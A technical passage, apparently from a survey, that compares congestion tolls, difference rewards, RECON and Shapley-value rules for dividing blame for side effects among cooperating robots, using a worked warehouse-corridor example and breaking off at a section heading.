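The nth robot spends n/10 minutes in the corridor and delays each of the n − 1 others by a tenth of a minute, so it adds (2n − 1)/10 minutes in all. If each robot must count this total, the fifth enters because it adds 0.9 minutes, and the sixth takes the bypass because entering would add 1.1 minutes, more than the bypass's 1. The toll is the part of the total that falls on the other robots, (n − 1)/10. With five robots inside, each spends 0.5 minutes in the corridor and pays a toll of 0.4. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) traces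 such tolls to the economist Arthur Pigou's work of 1920.

The five charges of 0.9 add up to 4.5, although the robots spend a total of 2.5 minutes in the corridor. The sum is too high because the rule charges every robot as if it were the last to arrive. If the robots arrived one by one and each was charged only for the time it added, the charges would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which add up to 2.5. Equal charges of 0.5 would also add up to 2.5, but 0.5 minutes is the time each robot already spends in the corridor. A robot that counted nothing more would behave as it did before, and the corridor would fill up again. The charge that steers the robots correctly is therefore not a fair share of the delay.

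Tolls can also determine which agents travel. In an example from *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026), travellers value a trip at anything from 0 to 1, and the delay x equals the share of them who go. Without a toll, half of them travel. A toll of x raises the cost of a trip from x to 2x, so only the third who value it most still go, and the total benefit after subtracting delays rises from 1/8 to 1/6.

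### How much selfish routing can cost

The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) defines as the worst-case ratio of the total cost at equilibrium to the total cost under the best allocation. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this ratio is at most 4/3 on any network where each road's delay is linear (a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the traffic) and no single user noticeably affects the delay.

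The ten robots reach the 4/3 bound exactly, since 10/7.5 = 4/3. But that bound assumes infinitesimally small agents, and for discrete agents like these robots, the ratio can be as high as 5/2 with linear delays. Neither bound covers the blocked corridor in the running example, where the harm jumps from 0 to 12.

Without tolls, adding a road can make every traveller worse off. In Wolpert and Tumer's example of Braess' paradox, six travellers split evenly between two routes and each incur a cost of 83. When a low-cost link opens between the routes, the first traveller to use it saves 2 but adds 28 to the combined cost of the others. More travellers follow, and at the new equilibrium each incurs a cost of 92. A toll of 28 would have kept the first traveller off the link. In Wolpert and Tumer's network simulations, routers that always chose the shortest path had costs per packet up to 32% higher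 than routers trained on estimated difference rewards.

When users are infinitesimal, tolls equal to the delay each user imposes on others make every equilibrium optimal. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that with discrete agents, at least one equilibrium is still optimal, but the worst one can be worse than without tolls.

This can happen with just two robots. Each has a home aisle, and work in an aisle takes each robot there one minute for every robot in it. Working in the other robot's aisle takes an extra 1.5 minutes. If the robots start in each other's aisles, each takes 2.5 minutes. Without tolls, the first robot goes home, because sharing its own aisle takes only 2 minutes. The second robot would then take 3.5 minutes, so it goes home too, and each finishes in 1 minute. With tolls, the first robot must also count the minute it would add to the second robot's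 work. Going home then counts as 3 minutes, more than its current 2.5, so it stays. The same is true for the second robot, so both stay in the wrong aisles and take a total of 5 minutes instead of 2.

The tolls satisfy the factored property, because an agent going home alone would raise the total from 5 minutes to 5.5. But the property only covers changes by one agent at a time, and solving this problem requires two agents to change at once.

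### Tolls in simulated traffic

Designers of self-driving cars can apply such charges without collecting money by writing the toll into the reward from which a car learns. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) did this in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a small simulated network with two routes. They measured how much a car delays the others by rerunning the simulation without it. Across three learning algorithms, cars rewarded only for reducing their own travel time averaged 62 to 66 seconds, and human drivers averaged 64 to 70. When the reward included the delay to everyone else, the cars averaged 58 to 59 seconds and the humans 51 to 52. On this network, the best outcome for the whole system is an equilibrium even without the charge, so the charge mainly helped the algorithms find it.

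Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, moved to the street networks of Ingolstadt and Provins. Each car's reward was

rᵢ = −eᵢ − β · mᵢ

where eᵢ is its own travel time, mᵢ is the delay it causes all other vehicles, and β is the weight on that delay. In Ingolstadt, 40% of 1,035 vehicles switched from human drivers to self-driving. The table gives the change in average travel time compared with the period before the switch.

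| | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (β = 0) | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter |
| Charge with β = 0.1 | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter |

The benefit to human drivers is fairly clear. The gain for all vehicles is about as large as the standard deviation across the three repetitions, so it is less certain.

A weight of 0.1 is surprisingly low, because in theory each car's interest matches the system's at β = 1. A car's own travel time plus the delay it causes others is exactly the amount it adds to the total, so that weight makes the reward a difference reward for total travel time. Yet in Ingolstadt, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 made the change for all vehicles 0.5 percentage points worse, which erased the gain, and in Provins a weight of 1 also made the total worse. The most likely reason is that the charge is too noisy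 to learn from, since each car's mᵢ adds up small changes in the trips of about a thousand other vehicles while hundreds of cars are changing their routes at once.

The charge can also burden some agents much more than others. When Psarou and colleagues applied it only to the 10% of self-driving cars with the most influence on traffic, those cars were 0.18% slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the self-driving cars exempt from the charge were 4.21% faster.

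*Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026) proves that with linear delays, a voluntary fee for priority can produce the best traffic flow if the fee on each road equals the delay a user imposes on others there. Warehouse planners often use rougher penalties. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) describes a planner that penalises the squares on routes it has already planned, so that later robots spread out. This takes little computation, but it doesn't measure the harm a robot causes.

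### Double charges and zero charges in the corridor

In Case I, giving either A or B a small shelf would reduce the penalty from 12 to 0, so the rule charges A and B 12 each and C and D nothing. The charges total 24 for a harm of 12.

Each charge is correct for each robot considered alone, since either could have prevented the whole harm. But if both respond at once, one of them takes the detour unnecessarily. *WONDER* (2026) measured a much milder form of this problem in drones that provide radio coverage. For 82.1% of 3,726 pairs of drones, estimates that changed one plan at a time overstated the effect of making both changes together. The average overstatement across all pairs was 1%, compared with 100% in the corridor. Letting the robots replan one at a time solves the problem, because B's charge drops to zero once A has left.

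The harm in Case II is overdetermined, so no single swap lowers the penalty and every robot's charge is zero. The total charge is therefore zero for a harm of 12, and it would still be zero if the harm were much larger. Replanning one at a time doesn't help either, because no robot has a reason to change its plan first, as with the two robots in the wrong aisles.

The same thing happens to credit for good work. In Moghaddasi's simulation, if two crews treat the same cell in the same way, neither gets credit, even if their work stopped the fire there, because either crew alone would have been enough.

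The gap between the total charges and the total harm depends on the shape of the penalty. In Case II, the charges add up to 72 for a harm of 36 with the pairwise penalty, and to about 9.4 for a harm of 15.1 with the logarithmic one. The rule tends to overcharge when each additional robot adds more harm than the one before, and to undercharge when each adds less.

D++, a variant of the rule, addresses a related problem with tasks that succeed only if several agents act together, such as lifting a heavy object. When the group is still too small, removing one agent changes nothing, so, as Moghaddasi explains, D++ adds imagined copies of the agent and measures how the result changes. This would flag a robot that is alone in the corridor, since a copy of it would cause a harm of 12. It does not help in Case II, where the corridor is already blocked and another large shelf makes no difference.

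Charging each robot in order for the harm it adds works better. Suppose A plans first and takes the corridor, which causes no harm. B would add 12 by following, so it takes the detour if its slack allows, and C does the same for the same reason. The corridor stays open and no robot wastes time. The drawback is that A gets the short route only because it planned first. The Shapley value removes this arbitrary advantage by averaging over all possible orders.

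### What the rule needs to know

To calculate a charge, a program has to know what the harm would have been in a situation that never occurred. In the corridor this is easy, because counting the large shelves is enough. In traffic, a formula for the delay on each road can take the place of repeated simulations. *Integrated Routing and Intersection Control for Mixed Traffic* (2026) routes connected cars by the quantity

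τ(N) + N · τ′(N)

where τ(N) is the delay on a road with N vehicles and τ′(N) is how fast that delay grows with each additional one. The first term is the car's own delay and the second is what it adds for everyone else. For the ten-robot corridor this comes to N/5, or 1.0 with five robots inside, close to the exact charge of 0.9.

Without a formula, the program must rerun the situation for each agent. *Look Back* (2026) reports that this takes 1 + K evaluations per episode for K agents. That is modest for one episode, but training takes many episodes. In Ingolstadt, about 414 cars learning over 10,000 simulated days required 4.14 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues reduced this to about 2.46 million by charging only the 40% of cars with the most influence, which kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

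A third option is to train a neural network to predict the group's result and take the differences from its predictions, but these differences can be far off even when the predictions are accurate. In Moghaddasi's results, four such networks predicted the team's results well, with an R² of about 0.9 (1 would be perfect), but the credit calculated from their predictions for individual actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replay. This can happen because one agent's effect is small compared with the random variation in how a fire develops.

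The program also needs a default to put in the agent's place. The default affects the size of an agent's charge but not which of its moves is better, because it cancels when the agent compares two of them. Suppose the default in Case I is a coin toss between a large shelf and a small one. The expected penalty with A replaced is then 6, so A's charge falls from 12 to 6. B's charge also falls to 6, and the two now add up to exactly 12. In Case II the charges are still zero. The size of a charge is therefore weak evidence of how much blame an agent deserves unless the default has its own justification.

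A good default also makes learning easier. Wolpert and Tumer's *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* compared several defaults in a problem where 60 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar that is best when neither empty nor crowded. Replacing the agent with an average visitor, spread over all seven nights, quickly led to the best possible attendance. Replacing it with someone who stays at home worked nearly as well and required much less information, because each agent then needs to know only how many people came on its own night. For the corridor, this favours a default that doesn't count towards the harm, such as a small shelf or no robot.

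These two defaults can have different effects. The proof that individual and group gains match requires the subtracted term to be the same whatever the agent does. A default that changes only the shelf leaves the robot where it is, so the subtracted term can depend on where the robot chose to go. This causes no trouble in the running example, where small shelves are harmless everywhere. But suppose a small shelf next to B's large one caused a harm of 4. A's charge would then be 12 − 4 = 8 in the corridor and 0 on the detour. If the extra time on the detour were worth 10, the group would be better off with A on the detour, because that would prevent a harm of 12. But A would stay in the corridor, because leaving would reduce its own charge by only 8. Removing A from the warehouse altogether restores the match, because the subtracted term is then the same wherever A goes.

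## Blame from changing one agent's part of the state

In Case II the difference reward assigns no blame, because no robot could have kept the corridor open on its own. Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented the algorithm RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors) at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2025. It divides the full penalty of 12 among the robots in both cases. Like the difference reward, RECON compares the actual harm with the harm after a change to one agent. It then rescales the results to add up to the joint penalty, and in doing so also assigns blame to robots that had nothing to do with the harm.

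### Pricing the joint plan

Each robot first computes a naive policy for its own task. A central program, the metareasoner, then evaluates these policies together. Its monitor estimates the joint penalty when all the robots follow their policies at once, and its blame resolver divides that penalty among them.

The monitor can measure a harm only if it has a model of that harm. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the designer writes this model or that people supply it through feedback, as in the method of Choudhury and colleagues. RECON therefore can't detect that a blocked corridor inconveniences workers unless the model already includes that harm.

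The penalty must also depend only on the joint state, not on the robots' actions. A penalty for a blocked corridor meets this condition, but a penalty for the noise of two robots pushing boxes at the same time meets it only if the designer records "is pushing" as part of each robot's state.

RECON starts with every local penalty at zero and compares the joint penalty with a tolerance that the designer sets. If the joint penalty is no higher than the tolerance, the local penalties stay at zero and the robots have no reason to change their plans. With a tolerance of 15, for example, RECON would ignore the blocked corridor. The experiments use a tolerance of zero, so any harm leads to blame. The tolerance applies to the plan as a whole, so once the joint penalty exceeds it, the blame resolver also assigns blame in states where the harm is small.

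### Which features may change

Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe a state by its features and sort these into three kinds:

- *Local features* belong to one agent, which controls them through its actions. A robot's position is an example.
- *Fixed global features* affect all the agents, but no agent can change them. For underwater robots, ocean currents are an example.
- *Changeable global features* describe parts of the environment that the agents can alter, such as the locations and sizes of the shelves they move.

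The monitor calculates the penalty from the changeable global features alone. The *counterfactual neighbours* of a joint state are the joint states that differ from it only in those features. RECON keeps the neighbours that the agents could reach from their starting state. For each agent, it then uses only the neighbours in which the features under that agent's control have changed.

In the running example, A's counterfactual neighbour is the same state with A's shelf swapped for a small one. If the warehouse had no small shelves, the agents could not reach that state, and RECON would leave it out.

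This restriction is meant to avoid the incorrect blame that comparisons over all features can produce. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that changing a robot's location, for example, gives no information about the effect of its shelf.

This argument applies better to some other rules than to RECON. If A moves one square along the corridor, the penalty is still 12. A rule that averaged over A's alternatives would include many moves like this and understate A's part in the harm. RECON uses only the best alternative, so moves that leave the penalty unchanged don't lower A's blame. In the running example, changing a robot's position instead of its shelf would produce the same blame, because moving A out of the corridor in Case I also reduces the penalty to zero.

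The restriction saves a lot of computation. In the warehouse simulation, a robot has 225 possible positions and carries a big shelf, a small shelf or no shelf. RECON checks at most two alternatives if only the shelf can change, and 674 if the position can change too.

The distinction between the kinds of feature is not clear-cut, however. A shelf's location counts as a changeable global feature and a robot's position as a local one, but a shelf being carried is always where its robot is. The harm in the corridor depends on both the shelf's size and location, so a designer has to decide which of them the comparison may change.

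### The two formulas

RECON first gives each agent i a score in the joint state s:

bᵢ(s) = ½ · [R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

R(s) is the joint penalty, written here as a positive number. The minimum is over agent i's reachable counterfactual neighbours s′, so it is the lowest penalty agent i could have brought about alone. R* is the highest joint penalty in any joint state. ε is a small positive number (0.0001 in the experiments) that prevents division by zero in the rare states where every score would otherwise be zero.

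The blame is then the agent's share of the joint penalty, in proportion to its score:

Bᵢ(s) = R(s) · bᵢ(s) / Σ bⱼ(s)

where the sum is over all agents j, including i.

The difference R(s) − min R(s′) is the harm that the agent could have prevented. It is negative if every alternative would have been worse, and it always lies between −R* and R*. Rustagi and Saisubramanian add R* and halve the result, which moves the score into the range from 0 to R*, so that blame can't be negative or larger than the joint penalty. The rescaling also gives a score of R*/2 to an agent that could have prevented nothing.

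### Blame in the corridor

The figures below come from applying Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formulas to the four-robot example, with R* = 12 and ε small enough to ignore. They do not work through this example themselves.

| | Penalty now | Lowest penalty after own swap | Score | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case I:** A and B, each | 12 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| **Case I:** C and D, each | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
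| **Case II:** A, B, C and D, each | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

In Case I the blame adds up to 12, whereas the difference reward assigns a total of 24. But C and D together receive a third of the blame, although neither is in the corridor and changing their shelves would make no difference.

In Case II, the formula splits the blame equally, so D, which is outside the corridor, receives as much as each of the three robots blocking it. The formula cannot distinguish D from the others because no single swap helps.

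An agent that could have prevented the worst possible harm scores R*, and an uninvolved agent scores half of that. The robots that cause a harm can therefore receive at most twice as much blame as an uninvolved robot, and in a large fleet the uninvolved robots receive most of the blame. Suppose 100 robots carry large shelves and only A and B are in the corridor. A and B receive blame of about 0.24 each and the other 98 robots about 0.12 each, so the uninvolved robots receive 96% of the total.

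The shares also become more equal when the current harm is far below the worst possible harm. Suppose the robots in Case I could also block a fire exit elsewhere, which would raise the maximum penalty to 120. The corridor is unchanged, but A and B now score 66 each and C and D score 60. The blame is about 3.14 each for A and B and 2.86 each for C and D. The gap between a robot that blocks the corridor and one that doesn't has shrunk from 2 to less than 0.3. A designer who adds one severe but unlikely harm to the monitor's model therefore makes the blame for all the ordinary harms more equal across robots.

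A different score would avoid some of this. If each agent's score were ε plus the harm it could have prevented (counted as zero if negative), then in Case I, A and B would receive 6 each, and C and D would receive almost nothing. In Case II, all four scores would equal ε, and each robot would again receive 3. So the blame on bystanders in Case I comes from the rescaling, which isn't needed to divide the blame in Case II.

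However, Rustagi and Saisubramanian want agents already doing their best to receive less blame, and that simpler score would lose this feature. For example, suppose the penalty is 12 for every pair of large shelves in the corridor. A and B are in the corridor with large shelves, C is in the corridor with a small one, and D waits outside with a large one. The penalty is 12. If C switched to a large shelf, there would be three pairs and the penalty would be 36, so C's difference is 12 − 36 = −24. The maximum penalty, with four large shelves in the corridor, is 72. The scores are then 42 each for A and B, 24 for C and 36 for D, and the blame is 3.5 each for A and B, 2 for C and 3 for D.

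C receives less blame than D because its only alternative is worse. This changes if C can also reach the state of carrying no shelf, which the warehouse simulation includes. Its best alternative then leaves the penalty at 12, its score rises to 36, and C and D receive the same blame, about 2.8 each. An agent therefore no longer receives less blame if it has an alternative that is just as harmless as what it is doing.

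### From joint states to one table per robot

Blame belongs to a joint state, but a robot that plans alone only knows its own local state. RECON therefore turns the blame values into a table for each robot, with one penalty per local state:

Rᵢ(sᵢ) = Bᵢ(s)

where sᵢ is agent i's local state within the joint state s. The difficulty is that many joint states contain the same local state. A can be in the corridor with a large shelf while B, C and D are in any of several places, and A's blame is different each time. The values below are for four robots with large shelves, the threshold penalty and R* = 12.

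| Other robots in the corridor | A's blame if A is in the corridor | A's blame if A is outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

A's table holds only one number per column. Rustagi and Saisubramanian give no rule for combining the values in either the preprint or the later conference version. Read literally, their algorithm goes through the joint states and overwrites the entry each time, so the result depends on the order in which a program lists the states.

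The choice matters because A has a reason to avoid the corridor only if its penalty is higher inside than outside. There are eight possible arrangements of B, C and D inside or outside the corridor, and the possible rules give quite different results.

| Rule for combining the values | In the corridor | Outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the eight arrangements | 3 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| Largest value | 4 | 3 | 1 |
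| Smallest value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last value written, if the list ends with B, C and D all inside | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Under the last two rules, A's table gives it no reason to change its route, although RECON has correctly identified A as one of the robots blocking the corridor in Case I.

The conflict would be smaller if RECON used only the joint states that occur under the naive policies. The pseudocode covers every joint state, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian also explain that the penalties reflect the naive joint policy and give no information about harms under other policies. Only the narrower reading is practical for large teams, since 25 robots on a grid of 225 squares have about 6 × 10⁵⁸ combinations of positions. Some conflict would remain even then, because a robot's moves slip to a neighbouring square 20% of the time, so A will sometimes reach the corridor with B and sometimes after B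 has left.

The formal definition of a local state could also remove most of the conflict, because it includes the changeable global features. A's own state would then contain the location and size of every shelf, so A could tell whether B was blocking the corridor. But B's movements would change A's local state, which contradicts transition independence, and every robot's table would grow rapidly with the size of the team. The conflict does arise in the warehouse simulation, where a robot's state includes only the shelf it is carrying. A learned model that later generalises the penalties may effectively average conflicting values, depending on the model and on how often each value appears in its training data.

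A more principled repair would weight each value by how likely it is. Becker and colleagues did something similar for transition-independent problems. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) describes their algorithm, which builds sets of augmented MDPs that incorporate the joint reward into each agent's local reward. Each augmented MDP reflects how likely the other agent is to reach the states that matter, and the algorithm covers every policy the other agent might follow. It finds an optimal joint policy but takes far more computation than filling in one table.

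With RECON's blame values, such weights would give A less reason to stay out of a crowded corridor than a quiet one. If B, C and D are each in the corridor 10% of the time, independently, A's expected blame is 1.06 in the corridor and 0.06 outside, a gap of 1.0. If they are each there 90% of the time, it is 3.02 and 2.67, a gap of 0.35. The smaller gap is partly correct, since a corridor that is already blocked cannot become more blocked. But if all four robots plan this way, none of them has much reason to leave. The weights also become outdated as soon as the other robots replan.

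In Case II, shown in the row for two other robots in A's blame table, A's blame falls from 3 to 2 if it leaves, even though B and C still block the corridor and the harm remains 12. In Wolpert and Tumer's terms, the rule is not factored, because A's own result improves while the group's does not. This happens to help here because it gives one robot a reason to leave first, which the difference reward cannot do. With all four robots in the corridor, A's blame is 3 whether it stays or leaves, so the deadlock returns.

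No rule for combining the values can fully solve the problem, because separate penalties cannot reproduce the joint one. For two identical robots, the table needs one penalty for "inside" and one for "outside". Two robots outside cause no harm, so the penalty for "outside" must be 0. One robot inside and one outside also cause no harm, so the penalty for "inside" must be 0 too. The penalties for two robots inside then add up to 0, but the joint penalty is 12.

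### How RECON compares with other methods

Rustagi and Saisubramanian support their choice of method with a table that compares RECON with six others. They call a method scalable if it can generate counterfactuals for a few hundred agents with little computation. The last column concerns comparisons specific to the side effect.

| Method | Scalable | Decentralised planning | Agents of different types | Harm-specific comparisons |
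|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Difference reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | After changes |
| Action not taken | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D++ | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wonderful life utility | No | Yes | No | No |
| Value decomposition | No | No | Yes | No |
| RECON | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several of these marks are hard to defend. The wonderful life utility is a difference reward with a fixed default, yet the two rows differ on scalability and on agents of different types. Tumer and Wolpert tested the utility with up to 1,000 agents in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. Each agent had one measuring device with its own error and decided whether to include it in a group. The goal was to bring the group's average error as close to zero as possible. As the number of devices grew, the results improved only about as fast as those of random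 selection, so the utility was not a very good guide at that scale. But the calculation was feasible, and the devices were not identical.

The "no" for agents of different types may come from *Credit Assignment For Collective Multiagent RL With Global Rewards*, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian cite for this utility. That paper studies problems in which agents affect one another through their collective influence, regardless of their identities, but the utility itself doesn't require this assumption.

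The table's marks for D++ are wrong in the other direction. The standard version adds hypothetical partners that are all copies of the agent. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, found that simulated rovers trained this way failed to coordinate when a site needed rovers of several types, because copies of one rover can't supply the other types. They had each rover learn which types of partner to add, and this version outperformed a random choice of partners by over 40%. The "yes" in the table fits only this modified method. The "no" for scalability seems too harsh. If a site needs three rovers, D++ has to add at most two hypothetical partners for each rover, however large the team is.

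*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) instead trains neural networks to divide a team's value into one term per agent. The networks need only the team's reward, whereas difference rewards and RECON require knowledge of the whole system's state. Because the terms are added together, they cannot represent the blocked corridor exactly, for the same reason that RECON's local tables cannot. The "no" for decentralised planning is fair because the agents have to learn together, though each can afterwards act on its own term.

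The computation a method needs also depends on how much is needed to evaluate each counterfactual. In the corridor, RECON only has to count shelves again. For teams of language models, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a straightforward counterfactual estimate as requiring too much computation when the models generate long texts.

RECON's clearest advantage in the table is in the last column, where it alone has an unqualified "yes". But this column mostly reflects how earlier researchers set up their comparisons, which a designer can change, as Rustagi and Saisubramanian do when they adapt the difference reward for their experiments. The row for actions not taken has no citation but probably refers to Tumer and Khani's *Learning from Actions Not Taken in Multiagent Systems*, in which an agent estimates the reward it would have received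 for each of its other actions. If that reward were the joint penalty, the estimates would be about the side effect too.

The Shapley value can divide any quantity that has a value for every group of agents. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern first determine how much blame each group deserves for a bad outcome that its members could have worked together to avoid, then use the Shapley value to divide that blame among individuals. The amount of computation is a serious objection, because the number of groups doubles with each added agent. Four robots form 16 possible groups, including the empty one, while 100 robots form about 10³⁰.

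## Sharing blame by considering every group of agents

How well the result divides blame determines whether so much computation is worthwhile. Case II, where A, B and C block the corridor, is a good test because no single swap helps, but any two together do. A rule that tests groups as well as individuals can use this difference.

For a group S, let Δ(S) be the penalty that disappears when all members of S switch to small shelves and everything else stays the same. In Case I, Δ(S) is 12 if S contains A or B, and 0 otherwise. In Case II, it is 12 if S contains at least two of A, B and C, and 0 otherwise. Adding D to a group doesn't change Δ(S) in either case.

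### The Shapley value

Suppose the robots switch their shelves one at a time in a random order, and each robot receives blame for the drop in the penalty when it switches. A robot's Shapley value is its average blame over all possible orders. With four robots, there are 24 orders.

In Case I, the penalty drops to 0 as soon as A or B switches. Each of them comes before the other in half of the orders, so A and B receive 6 each, and C and D receive nothing. In Case II, the penalty drops when the second of A, B and C switches. Each is second in a third of the orders, so each receives 4, and D receives nothing.

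As a formula, agent i's blame is

βᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S)]

where n is the number of agents and the sum is over all groups S without i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A in Case II, the second bracket is 12 for the groups {B}, {C}, {B, D} and {C, D}, and 0 for the rest. Each of those four groups has a weight of 1/12, which again gives 4.

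The blame adds up to 12 in both cases. RECON's does too, but RECON assigns 2 each to C and D in Case I, and 3 to D in Case II.

### Banzhaf index and average participation

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare the Shapley value with four other rules.

The *Banzhaf index* uses the same differences but gives every group the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. In Case II, A can join eight groups of other robots and makes a difference of 12 to four of them, so its blame is 6. B and C also receive 6 each, so the total blame is 18, which is more than the harm of 12.

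Triantafyllou and colleagues introduce *average participation*, which first identifies the pivotal agents, those that make a difference to at least one group. It then divides each group's Δ(S) equally among the group's pivotal members and averages over all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups. In Case I, A receives 12 from each of its four groups without B and 6 from each of its four groups with B, so its blame is 72/15, or 4.8. In Case II, A receives 6 from each of four of its groups, 4 from each of two and nothing from the remaining two, so its blame is 32/15, or about 2.13.

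*Marginal contribution* blames each agent for what it could have prevented alone. In the corridor, this is the difference reward described earlier. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have prevented.

| Rule | Case I: A, B, C, D | Total | Case II: A, B, C, D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 12 | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 12 |
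| Banzhaf index | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 12 | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 18 |
| Average participation | 4.8, 4.8, 0, 0 | 9.6 | 2.13, 2.13, 2.13, 0 | 6.4 |
| Marginal contribution | 12, 12, 0, 0 | 24 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | any split of 12 between A and B | 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Under average participation, an agent's blame depends, oddly, on the number of bystanders. If A and B were the only robots in the warehouse, each would receive 6 in Case I. With C and D present, A and B each receive 4.8, and their shares fall towards 4.5 as more bystanders are added, although nothing in the corridor has changed.

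### Properties of a blame rule

Triantafyllou and colleagues study teams that share one reward. A team that follows the joint policy π has an expected discounted return of J(π). The team's inefficiency Δ is the best possible expected return minus J(π). Δ(S) is the most that the members of S could raise the expected return by changing their policies together while everyone else's stay fixed. If the return is the negative of the joint penalty, this matches the corridor example, except that the comparison is between whole policies instead of single states.

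The table lists their main properties. βᵢ is agent i's blame, and a prime marks the values after a change.

| Property | In words | In symbols | Rules that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Total blame never exceeds the inefficiency | Σ βᵢ ≤ Δ | Shapley, average participation, max-efficient rationality |
| Efficiency | Total blame equals the inefficiency | Σ βᵢ = Δ | Shapley |
| Rationality | No group gets more blame than it could have prevented | Σ βᵢ over S ≤ Δ(S), for every S | Max-efficient rationality |
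| Symmetry | Agents that make the same difference to every group get the same blame | βᵢ = βⱼ if Δ(S ∪ {i}) = Δ(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j | All except max-efficient rationality |
| Invariance | An agent that makes no difference to any group gets no blame | βᵢ = 0 if Δ(S ∪ {i}) = Δ(S) for every S | All five |
| Contribution monotonicity | Blame depends only on the differences an agent makes, and doesn't fall when they grow | βᵢ′ ≥ βᵢ if Δ′(S ∪ {i}) − Δ′(S) ≥ Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S) for every S | Shapley, Banzhaf, marginal contribution |
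| Performance monotonicity | An agent's blame doesn't rise when it adopts a policy at least as good for the team | βᵢ′ ≤ βᵢ if J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≥ J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) | Marginal contribution |

"Efficiency" here does not refer to computing time. In the last row, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents, which don't change.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues take this result from the economist Peyton Young and prove it for their setting. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also builds on the Shapley value, for agents whose actions have uncertain effects. RECON satisfies efficiency but not invariance, as the blame it assigns to C and D in Case I shows.

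### Why no rule can have everything

The Shapley value lacks performance monotonicity, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can combine this property with efficiency, symmetry and invariance.

Their proof uses two agents that each choose action 0, 1 or 2 once. The table gives the team's reward.

| | Agent 2 takes 0 | Agent 2 takes 1 | Agent 2 takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes 0** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
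| **Agent 1 takes 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 takes 2** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Agent 2 always takes action 0. If agent 1 also takes action 0, the reward is 0 and the inefficiency is 2. Either agent could have prevented all of this inefficiency by taking action 2, so symmetry requires that they share the blame equally. Efficiency requires their blame to sum to 2, so each agent gets 1.

Suppose agent 1 takes action 1 instead, which raises the reward to 0.9 and lowers the inefficiency to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer help, since every reward in the middle row is 0.9, and it adds nothing to agent 1's ability to reach a reward of 2. By invariance, agent 2's blame is therefore 0, and by efficiency, agent 1 gets the full 1.1. This is more than agent 1's earlier blame of 1, even though it improved the team's result.

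This matters when agents choose their behaviour to reduce their own blame. Agent 1 would prefer action 0 to action 1, even though action 0 is worse for the team. Action 2 is the best action and would leave agent 1 with no blame, so the problem arises only if something rules out action 2, such as too little slack or a learning method that moves in small steps.

Average participation gets this example right, because agent 1's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73. But the rule leaves a third of the remaining inefficiency unassigned. It also satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies when a policy change leaves the same agents pivotal. Agent 2 stops being pivotal in this example, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

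Case II leads to the same conflict more directly. Suppose B and C are blocking the corridor and A is outside. A can't reduce the harm, so invariance gives it no blame. If A then enters, the harm is still 12. The team's result is no worse, so performance monotonicity keeps A's blame at 0. The same argument applies to B and C, so no agent is blamed for a harm of 12, which violates efficiency. This argument doesn't need symmetry, but it does need performance monotonicity to cover changes that leave the result the same, as its definition does.

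In Case II, it helps that the Shapley value lacks performance monotonicity. If A takes the detour, its blame falls from 4 to 0 even though B and C still block the corridor, so A has a reason to leave first. The blame on B and C then rises to 6 each, which gives one of them a reason to follow, and the corridor clears when it does. Marginal contribution satisfies performance monotonicity and leaves all three robots where they are. The property is sensible when a change makes the result strictly better, but for overdetermined harm it rules out the incentive for the first robot to leave.

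### The gridworld and graph experiments

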